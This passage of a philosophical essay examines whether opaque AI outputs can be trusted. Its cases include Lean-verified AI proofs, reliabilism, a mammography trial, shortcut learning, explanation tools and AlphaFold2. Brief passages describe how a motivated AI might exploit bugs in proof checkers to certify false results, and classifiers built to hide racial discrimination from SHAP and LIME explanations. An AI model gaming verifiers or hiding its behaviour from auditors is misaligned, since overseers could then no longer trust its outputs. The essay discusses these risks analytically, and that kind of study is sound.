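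A day later, volunteers had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons for full confidence in it:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
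- The code proves that statement and not one that merely looks like it. Two separate tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof-checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages, accepted the file.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians have digested them, and puts this proof last. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a result about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, started out in a similar state. It had a Lean certificate when OpenAI released it in October, but apparently no human had understood it, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The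 Mathocalypse*.

### Who checks the checker?

Lean has had bugs, and Aaronson notes that some have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found several in Lean's kernel (the small part that checks every proof) and in other checkers. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

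Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. A false proof would have to get past all the checkers that people run on it. As with Goldman's experts, agreement among the checkers is stronger evidence if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Breitner also wrote a checker and a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Some program has to check that proof too. The regress ends with programs short enough for people to read and with several independent programs giving the same answer.

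Tymoczko was therefore partly right, because confidence that the checkers have no shared bug rests partly on experience. Aaronson notes, for example, that by November 2026 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas people had retracted several without one. But this is experience of the checkers. The mathematicians did not need a track record for the model that wrote the proof, and a model that was usually wrong could have produced a proof just as good.

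A successful check also applies only to the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof released with it. A reader of the written proof might therefore learn an argument that no program had checked. This resembles the problem of unfaithful explanations, since the readable text can differ from whatever establishes the result.

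Some philosophers doubt that an unreadable proof solves a mathematical problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof, which requires only that each step be valid, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. Valid proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without understanding the key ideas. AI can now produce valid proofs that are not intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede think that a real solution needs to be both. Their objection is more about what mathematicians want from a proof than about whether the theorem is true. They accept that a check in Lean secures certainty, and they point out that an intelligible argument can convey a grand idea without establishing the result.

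### Judging a source by its record

Most network outputs are not proofs, and there is no rulebook for checking whether a shadow on a scan is malignant, so people have to fall back on the reliability of the source. Goldman's reliabilism, proposed in 1979, holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if no one understands the process. He compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. When a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't true when a bad machine gets lucky.

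Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapt the view to computer simulations, under the name "computational reliabilism". They accept that most simulations are essentially opaque. Their principle is that a researcher S is justified in believing p, a claim about a simulation's results, if

1. S believes p because of the simulation m, and
2. m is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

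In Goldman's version, nobody needs a reason to think the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient, because it makes scientists' efforts to test their simulations look pointless. They require researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, so somebody needs grounds for trusting that program as well. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

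They list four sources of reliability. The right-hand column below applies them to the X-ray network.

| Source | For a simulation | For the X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the program solve its equations correctly, and do the results match measurements? | Does the software do the arithmetic correctly, and do the scores match biopsies and later diagnoses? |
| Robustness analysis | Do models with different structures give the same result? | Do networks with different designs and training data agree? |
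| History of successes and failures | How have earlier simulations of this kind turned out? | How have similar networks done in other hospitals? |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists have good grounds for trusting the simulation? | Do radiologists have good grounds for trusting the scores? |

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as much stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. But verification is less useful for a trained network, because the network can do its arithmetic correctly and still be wrong that a shadow on a scan is malignant. Trust in its results therefore depends almost entirely on validation, using cases where someone has found the right answer by other means.

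Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a cautious version of this approach. Astronomers make pictures of black holes by combining signals from radio telescopes around the world. There are so few telescopes that many different pictures fit the same data, and programs have to use assumptions to choose among them. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could use opaque networks for some of this work without being able to interpret them, but should trust the results only where other methods provide an independent check. Even when another method is available, the network is useful because it is faster. The famous picture published in 2019 came from data collected in 2017, and the backlog is growing.

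Their larger worry is the training data. Some proposed networks would learn from simulations of hot gas around a black hole. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, modellers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network that reproduced the simulations perfectly would inherit all of their mistakes, but it would still look reliable when checked against more simulations of the same kind.

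### A trial of mammography

The best evidence about a medical network's reliability comes from randomised trials, including a large one in mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of this trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two kinds of screening. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with suspicious areas marked by the program.

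Radiologists who used the program detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% with ordinary screening, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the program cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with ordinary screening. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance.

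The figure for interval cancers is in some ways more informative than the detection rate. Screening can pick up tumours that would never have caused any harm, and finding more of these would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. A woman with an interval cancer has a disease that screening did not catch in time. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the program let radiologists do much less reading without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that it will save lives. The researchers didn't need to know what the program was responding to. Randomisation made the two groups of women alike, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the difference in screening. The trial tested radiologists working with the program, so it does not show how well the program would do by itself.

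The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always relied on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. They have used lithium to treat mood disorders for decades and are still not sure why it works. London thinks that demanding an explanation can do harm, because medical theories are often wrong and a plausible mechanism can make a bad treatment look good. In a standard example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. A 1989 trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

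This is a good argument against demanding that people understand a network before anyone may use it. But trial results apply more widely for a medicine than for a network. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, and human bodies react to it in broadly similar ways. Doctors also know a good deal about which patients are likely to react differently, such as those with kidney disease. A network reacts to pixels, which can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or a technician puts a marker in a different corner of the image.

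### Records that mislead

John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network can score well for a bad reason. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH films did, so a network could score well partly by recognizing where a film came from. Their measure was the chance that a random film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random film without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new films from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana.

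Networks could also identify which of the two places a film came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by features such as the metal tokens that technicians put on the film to mark left and right. A program using only the hospital would have scored 0.861 on the original films by rating every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia. The drop in Indiana doesn't show exactly how much the network relied on this shortcut, since the films there may have differed in other ways. But its results at the first two places clearly exaggerated its ability to recognise pneumonia.

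A reliabilist can correctly reply that this network was never a reliable detector of pneumonia, and that the researchers found this out by testing it elsewhere. People can therefore discover some shortcuts without examining a network's internal workings, but they first have to think of a test that would expose the shortcut. Testing on thousands more films from the same two hospitals would only have made the network's record look better. People who know what a network responds to have a much better idea of where it might fail.

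Even a network that looks at the right features can mislead when it moves to a different group of patients. Let π be the share of shadows that are malignant, s the share of malignant ones that the network flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The probability that a flagged shadow is malignant is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If a network has the same figures as the imaginary radiologist from earlier, 80% for s and 10% for f, and 10% of shadows are malignant, a flag means a 47% chance of cancer. If the hospital starts to screen healthy people, and only one shadow in 200 is malignant, the same flag means a chance of about 4%. The same arithmetic applies to human readers, and anyone who knows the new value of π can correct for it. It is harder to correct for changes in s and f, which may shift if the new patients have smaller tumours or the images come from a different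 machine. Without knowing what the network relies on, nobody can work out the new values in advance, so somebody has to collect new cases and measure them.

Records are also hard to apply to one person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 38-year-old man has an X-ray in his hospital bed, taken with a portable machine. The network's past results are:

| Films | Share that the network got right |
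|---|---|
| All films | 95% |
| Patients under 40 | 97% |
| Portable machines | 80% |
| Patients under 40, portable machines | 9 out of 12 |

Each row accurately describes the network's record, but this man belongs to all four groups, so the rows don't settle how reliable the network is for him. The last group resembles him most, but it has only 12 films, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Narrowing the group further by his weight or smoking history would leave no films. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the generality problem for reliabilism. Computational reliabilism doesn't avoid it, because the definition requires m to be reliable without specifying which set of past uses counts.

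Radiologists' records raise the same problem, but their colleagues know something about what makes a film hard to read. They can say that portable machines often give blurred images, that the patient's age hardly matters here, and that this particular film is sharp. People often don't know which differences between patients affect a network's accuracy, so they can't tell which row to use. Researchers could find out some of this by altering films and rerunning the network, but they would then be investigating how it works and no longer relying on its record alone.

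### Using an opaque result as a lead

Scientists can sometimes use a neural network's output without having to trust it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas worth pursuing, and justification, in which they show that an idea is correct. A chemist may get a good idea from a dream, and nobody has to assess how reliable dreams are, because the evidence for the idea comes from later experiments. Duede argues that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, as they do with the protein structures that AlphaFold2 predicts, but not when they treat it as an idea to test.

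His main example is about knots, which mathematicians describe in two very different ways. Some of a knot's properties come from geometry, such as the volume of the space around it. Others come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have given about 25%, so there was probably something to find. The researchers then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the predictions. Three numbers stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope. They guessed at a formula, found knots for which it failed, revised it and proved that every knot K of the relevant kind satisfies

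$$|2\,\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the space around the knot gets, and c is a constant. The signature is therefore about half the slope, with a limit on the error. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as valid if the network's success had been a coincidence.

Duede holds that a network's past accuracy is enough to make its suggestions worth pursuing but typically falls short of the justification most disciplines require. This seems too strict for medicine, where a large trial is often the best justification anyone has for a treatment. It fits mathematics better, since no amount of past success counts as a proof.

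It can also be hard to tell whether people are using a network for discovery or justification. If the network flags a mammogram and a radiologist then looks for a tumour, the flag is only a lead. But the network also assigns low scores, and in the Swedish trial a low score meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. The low score served as the justification for skipping the second reading, so that decision depended on the network's reliability.

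### What comes with a proof

A formal proof contains the evidence for its own conclusion. The Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis includes every step a checker needs, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the check again. The result applies to this theorem and not to an average over many theorems, so no one has to decide which group of past proofs to compare it with. The proof's validity also doesn't depend on where it is used.

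A score of 0.87 for malignancy contains no such evidence. To check the score, doctors need outside evidence, such as a biopsy, and may have to wait years for it. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If the shadow is harmless, the score may still have been reasonable, since about 13 in 100 shadows with a well-calibrated score of 0.87 are harmless. Sometimes the outcome is never available, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a risk score and so cannot learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

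Some medical outputs can be partly checked without knowing how they were produced. When a program marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot and judge it, much as a mathematician can check a counterexample. But when the program finds nothing suspicious, the radiologist has no spot to check and has to either read the whole image again or rely on the program's track record.

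## Does essential opacity defeat the comparison with experts?

A radiologist who relies on a network's low score because of its track record is in roughly the patient's position. Critics of the expert analogy think one difference spoils the comparison: the patient's radiologist has colleagues who can follow the reasoning, and the network has none. To count against relying on the network, this objection needs three premises:

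1. It is reasonable to rely on an expert partly because the expert's peers can survey the reasons for a judgement.
2. No human can survey a deep network's reasons.
3. Nothing else does for people who rely on a network what peers do for people who rely on an expert.

If all three premises are true, experts and networks differ in a way that Ross's argument doesn't account for, and accuracy alone can't make up for the difference. Critics often leave out the third premise, but the objection fails without it, because a system that lacks one safeguard may still have another good one.

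Philosophers often treat the second premise as settled. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) asserts that virtually all machine learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, to developers as well as users. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that this opacity concerns what experts could know after research, not just what they know now. Boge and Paul Grünke have a separate term, "fundamentally opaque", for a process whose relevant elements no one can know in full. The evidence in earlier sections supports such claims about a network's process but does not prove them about its reasons.

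The objection can hold despite this uncertainty. If a network scored a patient's film this morning, it doesn't help the patient that researchers might work out the network's reasons in ten years. For a decision made today, the objection requires only that nobody has surveyed those reasons and nobody is about to. If the opacity is essential, the problem is also permanent. Whether the expert analogy fails now therefore depends mostly on what peers contribute and whether anything can replace them.

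### Nobody to answer for the instrument

Koskinen's objection is about trust, and it is hard to answer because it doesn't assume that networks are inaccurate. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which is widely held in the philosophy of science. On this view, scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot check most of what those colleagues do. Trusting a colleague means more than expecting good results from her. If she invents data, she betrays the people who trusted her, whereas a faulty thermometer only disappoints them. Scientists don't trust one another blindly, since they document their work and review each other's papers. But these safeguards also depend on people, and a reviewer can be careless or dishonest.

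This account of trust covers instruments as long as somebody understands them. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. An astronomer who doesn't know how a detector works can likewise trust the people who designed it. But nobody, including its developers, can fully understand how an essentially opaque network works, so in Koskinen's view nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

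This missing person would have to answer for some value judgements. Suppose political scientists want to classify the events in a million newspaper reports as riots or peaceful protests. Research assistants would follow written rules, such as counting any event with broken windows as a riot. Critics could object that this rule treats a march of thousands as a riot if one person breaks a window. A network that learned from examples might rely partly on which neighbourhood a report mentions, but critics would have no written rule to object to.

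Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a network could count as a single "extended agent", with the scientist taking responsibility for the whole. The philosopher Andy Clark points out that people use their own memories without monitoring how they work, so perhaps they could use a network in the same way. Koskinen replies that scientists who use a familiar instrument without thinking can always step back and explain it, or trust somebody else to, but they can't do this with an opaque network. Scientists are also more careful about memory than Clark's comparison suggests, since historians question recollections before accepting them as evidence.

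If the scientist and the network aren't a single agent, the network becomes what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent. Scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, but they cannot hold it responsible for anything. Koskinen makes an exception for networks that only suggest ideas that scientists then justify by other means.

### Peters's replies

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen asks too much of a responsible person. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding its inner workings, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Developers can do the second for an opaque network, and Peters thinks the necessary trust view should require no more than that.

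Peters gives two arguments against requiring full understanding for responsibility. The first is that parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old son does, although they often don't know why he acts as he does and his brain is more complex than any existing AI. The second replaces "instrument" with "individual researcher" in Koskinen's sentence about instruments. No one, including the researcher, fully grasps how a researcher's mind works, so if responsibility required full understanding, no one could take responsibility for any researcher's conclusions, which is absurd.

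The argument about parents is weak, because parents who pay for a window their son broke don't give anyone a reason to believe what he says. Koskinen made a related point in a reply of May 2024, which Peters quotes. She accepts that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for their systems, but says they can't take "informed epistemic responsibility" because they can't explain on request how the system classified a particular case.

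The argument about researchers is much better. Koskinen answers it by distinguishing how a conclusion was reached from the reasons that support it. Scientists' minds may be opaque, but scientists can publish everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion, and this justification doesn't have to resemble the thinking that led to the conclusion. Koskinen thinks that with an opaque network there may be no such independent justification, only a rough account of how the network reached its result.

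In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) asks what "everything" includes. If it includes the processes in the scientist's brain, no scientist can provide it. If it doesn't, it is unclear why opacity is a problem for AI. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and defends the diagnosis by pointing to protein deposits in one region, describing her training on thousands of scans, and citing her accurate record. These are good reasons to accept the diagnosis, but developers can also describe a network's training and record, and use a second program to highlight the parts of the scan that most affected the network's output.

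SHAP, one of the programs Peters mentions, divides up a network's score among its inputs. Suppose a network estimates the risk that applicants will fail to repay a loan. With no information about an applicant, its average estimate is 20%. Learning only the applicant's debts would raise this to 40%, learning only the postcode would raise it to 30%, and learning both would raise it to 60%. SHAP averages what each input adds over the two possible orders of learning them:

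$$\text{debts: } \frac{(40-20)+(60-30)}{2} = 25 \qquad \text{postcode: } \frac{(30-20)+(60-40)}{2} = 15$$

The debts account for 25 of the 40 points that separate this applicant from the average, and the postcode accounts for the other 15. A colleague who reads a loan officer's file could not produce such a breakdown. But the breakdown doesn't show why the postcode affects the network's output. The network might be using it as a sign of income or of race.

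Such explanations can also mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that discriminated by race when they assessed real people, but not when they processed the artificial cases that SHAP and a similar program, LIME, use for their calculations. As a result, the explanations often failed to reveal the discrimination. Peters accepts that no single method is foolproof and recommends using several, along with tests such as hiding the highlighted features to see whether performance drops. But if the methods share a flaw, as SHAP and LIME did here, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

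A network can match two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, a training history and a track record. The third, the protein deposits, is harder to match. Another doctor can look at the deposits and judge whether they support the diagnosis, because independent medical evidence links such deposits to Alzheimer's. A highlighted region shows which part of the scan the network's output came from, but it supports the diagnosis in the same way only if a doctor recognises something there that bears on the disease.

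Peters is therefore right that scientists don't need full transparency, since no scientist could offer it either, but Koskinen is also right that a published reason lets other people judge a conclusion without trusting its source. Much then depends on how often explanation programs can identify considerations that people can judge. Peters suggests that trust comes in degrees, so research that uses opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than research done entirely by people. This seems more reasonable than saying that nobody can trust such research at all.

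### The case of AlphaFold2

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) challenges Koskinen with an example from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take a lot of time and money. DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Biologists rely on its predictions constantly, although nobody can fully explain how it makes them and biologists have no general theory of folding to compare them with.

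Ortmann thinks scientists are entitled to rely on AlphaFold2 because people have tested it well. In a competition called CASP, research groups predict the shapes of proteins that other scientists have worked out but not yet published, so no program can succeed by memorising the answers. The Decoder reports that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experiments do. On Ortmann's account, relying on an opaque system requires that trustworthy people have established its reliability for the context in question. This still involves trust between people, but those people are responsible for the test rather than the program's inner workings.

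The phrase "for the context in question" matters a good deal. Agarwal and McShan, in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*, describe potential weaknesses with proteins that are not rigid and compact. Research summarised by Berkeley Lab treats AlphaFold's predictions as very useful hypotheses that scientists should confirm by experiment, partly because the same protein chain can form more than one crystal structure. But experiments cannot keep up with the predictions. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, scientists had determined about 170,000 structures by 2020, mostly by experiment, whereas AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024. The paper reports that most scientists who use these predictions take them at face value.

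Some philosophers deny that such predictions amount to knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares AlphaFold's record to the odds in a lottery. Someone who holds one of a million tickets can be almost certain that the ticket will lose but doesn't know that it will. On this view, a prediction about a particular case is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory that is itself known. The paper still maintains that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, so it concludes that science can know a principle of folding that no human knows or could find out. It seems easier to accept either that a well-tested method can produce knowledge without a theory or that scientists use AlphaFold's predictions without strictly knowing them to be true.

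*The epistemic cost of opacity* similarly argues that when a doctor relies on an opaque system in a high-stakes case and the system is right, the doctor's belief isn't knowledge, because it is true by luck and could easily have been false. But even if this is correct, it doesn't settle whether the doctor should rely on the system. People reasonably act on many things they don't know. For example, a patient can reasonably get a CT scan because a radiologist suspects that a shadow is cancer, even if neither of them knows that it is.

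AlphaFold2 shows that it can be reasonable to rely on a system when nobody has surveyed the reasons for its outputs. But it is a favourable example, because a protein's shape does not depend on anyone's opinion and laboratories can establish it. Nobody can test a system that sorts riots from protests in the same way, because people disagree about the right answers. The example therefore does not remove Koskinen's worry about hidden value decisions, even if it refutes her general claim about opaque instruments.

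### Instrument, expert or neither?

CASP's assessors are a bit like inspectors who park lorries on a bridge and measure how far it bends. But inspectors also know some physics, which gives them reason to think that a bridge that holds lorries today will hold them tomorrow. With image classifiers, we have less knowledge of this kind to rely on. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured, printable patch that tends to make classifiers identify a scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have uncovered this weakness, because ordinary photographs don't contain the patch.

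This is one reason deep learning doesn't fit comfortably into the category of scientific instruments. Scientists normally rely on an instrument because its makers built it according to a theory of how it works. They rely on experts for other reasons, such as the experts' evidence and respect for the standards of their field. Duede argues that what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning is philosophically new and matches neither case. Duede still accepts that scientists can be justified in believing these models are reliable, and that recent research provides good evidence that they are. If Duede is right, relying on deep learning could still be reasonable, but not for the reason the expert analogy gives.

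In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) disputes the analogy itself, on which human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" and non-experts may therefore trust both blindly. The description of Boisseau's talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon* criticizes people for presenting such systems as if they were agents able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses".

The criticism works well against anyone who argues from shared opacity alone, since two things can both be opaque and still call for different treatment. It is weaker against Ross, who starts from the methods people use to establish that experts are trustworthy and claims that some of these methods would work for AI.

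Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy along similar lines. They say it was never meant to show that AI systems are experts, only that they could be sources of authority and trust. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case in which something can be both an instrument and an expert. Clarifying the analogy's purpose helps, but the main difficulty remains. Anyone who treats a network as an authority still needs grounds for doing so, and the question is whether those grounds are good enough without peers.

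Accuracy alone doesn't make something an expert. A home pregnancy test is more accurate than a doctor's guess, but it isn't an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) draw on accounts of expertise from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities and character. They conclude that AI systems cannot be experts, however well they predict. The University of Zurich's summary of the paper, *New Publication*, adds that AI systems can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

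On their view, a person who makes good use of an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it. The hybrid can be an expert, and people should trust it rather than the program. This fits a radiologist who uses a network's marks to decide where to look and then judges each spot, but not one who accepts low scores without looking at the films. The second radiologist can't explain or check what the network did, which is the same objection Koskinen raised against extended agents.

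### One reason among others

Even people who accept AI systems as authorities disagree about how far to defer to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange argues that users should treat an authoritative system's output as one piece of evidence among others rather than as a replacement for their own reasons.

The difference can be large. Suppose again that 10% of shadows are malignant, and that a radiologist and a network each flag 80% of malignant shadows and 10% of harmless ones. The radiologist flags a shadow and the network doesn't. A flag is eight times as likely for a malignant shadow as for a harmless one, and the absence of a flag is 20/90 times as likely. If their errors are unrelated, the odds of cancer are

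$$\frac{10}{90} \times \frac{80}{10} \times \frac{20}{90} \approx 0.2$$

which is a probability of about 16%. If the network's output simply replaced the radiologist's judgement, the probability would be about 2%. A doctor might reasonably order another scan at 16% and send the patient home at 2%.

Lange's view works best for people who have some evidence of their own. A patient who can't read an X-ray has nothing to add to the network's score and would probably do worse by mixing in a hunch. Hardwig likewise advised laypeople to defer to experts. On Lange's view, peers who can't survey the network or judge its reasons can still supply reasons that its score may not reflect.

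Opacity makes it harder to combine a network's score with other evidence. If two radiologists disagree, one can ask whether the other saw last year's film. Doctors can also find out whether a network received that film. If it didn't, the shadow's growth since then is extra evidence. If it did, they may not be able to tell whether the score already takes the growth into account, so they could count the same evidence twice or leave it out.

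### The charge of a double standard

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people demand more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers could provide. People ask a judge for reasons, not for an account of the judge's nerve cells, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that they should ask algorithms for similar explanations. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that higher standards for algorithms are sometimes justified, and named automated transport as one area their arguments affect.

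Koskinen accepts that Zerilli and colleagues may have a point about everyday decisions, where people often accept the results of an opaque mental process, but she denies that it applies to science. A scientist who says "I just have a feeling that this drug works" has not justified anything, so a network's unexplained output shouldn't count as a justification either. On her view, people who accept the network's output but not the scientist's feeling are the ones applying a double standard.

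This argument is persuasive about scientific theories, but science also depends on many small judgements that nobody justifies one by one. A biologist who counts cells under a microscope doesn't write down a reason for each cell. Colleagues check a sample of the counts, and they can check a network's counts in the same way.

Lawyers have debated a version of this question. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* quotes Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument that humans are not black boxes, because we can ask what reasons motivated them and examine the answers. The article replies that a justification doesn't have to come from a motive. This seems right, since a good argument for refusing a loan is just as good if it motivated nobody. But someone who suspects discrimination wants to know what actually caused the decision.

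There are also practical reasons to treat networks and people differently. If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. In practice their errors overlap because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but a second reading still helps. Running the same network twice on the same film normally gives the same answer, so the second run catches nothing new. If a hospital system replaced 1,000 radiologists with one network, every reading would share the same weaknesses, and the system would have more reason to find out what they were.

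Networks are easier to test than human experts because researchers can alter a network's inputs and run it again. Society can therefore reasonably require more testing and less explanation for networks than for people. These different standards can still be fair if they give people the same protection.

### What could replace a peer?

Whether people get the same protection depends on whether something else can do what peers do. Peers find errors in particular judgements, detect improper considerations, help to assign responsibility, and contest judgements on a layperson's behalf. As substitutes, defenders of opaque AI mainly propose reliability tests, audits by independent investigators who can alter inputs and inspect the system, and developers who take responsibility for it.

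| What peers do | Reliability test | Audit | Responsible developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the error in a particular judgement | No, it gives only a rate of errors | Sometimes, if auditors examine that case | Only by investigating the case as an auditor would |
| Detect improper considerations | Only if they affect the measured results | Often, if auditors think of the right one to test | Can remove known ones but cannot rule out others |
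| Help to assign responsibility | Shows what users could have known about the risk | Shows whether the developer took proper care | Can accept blame and pay compensation |
| Contest a judgement for someone | No | Yes, if the person can get one in time | Can reconsider, but has an interest in the outcome |

Errors in particular judgements are what reliability tests deal with worst. Suppose a network is right about 95% of films and a radiologist about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree about

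$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$$

of the films, or 14%. The network is right in about two thirds of these disagreements, so a hospital that always sided with it would do better than one that always sided with the radiologist. But the radiologist would still be right about nearly a third of the disputed films. Two radiologists who disagree can compare what they saw, which may reveal who is right. The network's record implies only that it is the better bet.

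A radiologist can still judge a network's conclusion by looking at the same film, without following the network's reasoning. In much of ordinary medicine, this can substitute for surveying the steps. It fails when a network detects something doctors can't see, as when networks identified patients' sex from retinal images before anyone knew what to look for. In the Crooked Timber post *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser argues that answers are fragile when they come without steps that people can survey, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. But if a network flags early cancer on a film that looks normal, even the most skilled radiologist may see nothing on the film to check the result against.

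Auditors may be better than peers at finding improper considerations. An auditor can change the postcode on 10,000 loan applications, keep everything else the same, and count how many of the model's decisions change. Colleagues can't run this test on a loan officer. But the auditor has to suspect first that the postcode matters. A peer who reads an officer's stated reasons can notice a consideration that nobody had thought to look for, such as an applicant's accent, if the officer wrote it down.

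Responsibility divides into parts that different people can take on. Other engineers can judge whether a developer was careless, for example by never testing a pneumonia network on films from a new hospital. Developers and hospitals can also answer for some value decisions. Let F be the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a missed cancer. If the network estimates the probability of cancer as p, a doctor who wants to minimise expected harm should order more tests when Mp is greater than F(1 − p), which means when

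$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 5% probability of cancer. People choose this threshold and can defend it publicly even if the network is opaque, provided its probabilities are accurate. Koskinen's concern about the lack of a responsible person applies only to choices embedded in the parameters during training, such as how to treat borderline cases or which patients' tumours the network misses more often. Audits can reveal some of these choices, and someone can then take responsibility for them.

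When the network itself makes a mistake, the question of fault moves to the people who chose, tested and supervised it, because a network cannot be careless with a patient as a radiologist can. Those people may have done everything properly and still be unable to explain why it missed a particular tumour. The patient could receive compensation without anyone being at fault, as people injured by vaccines do in some countries, but that wouldn't help anyone avoid further errors.

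Contesting a judgement is the hardest of these services to replace. A radiologist can answer a colleague's objection to a report, but there may be no one to answer an objection to the network's score. A radiologist can overrule the score if the hospital allows it and the film shows enough to judge by. An audit takes time and money, and one that covers 10,000 applicants may not resolve one applicant's complaint. The developer could investigate the complaint but would be judging its own product.

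### Versions of the analogy that survive

The expert analogy fails if it rests only on doctors and networks both being opaque to patients. It also fails if it means that people may rely on an accurate network wherever they would rely on an equally accurate expert, because the expert's peers provide some things that tests, audits and developers currently do not. This would be true even if networks were not essentially opaque, as long as nobody had surveyed the network's reasons.

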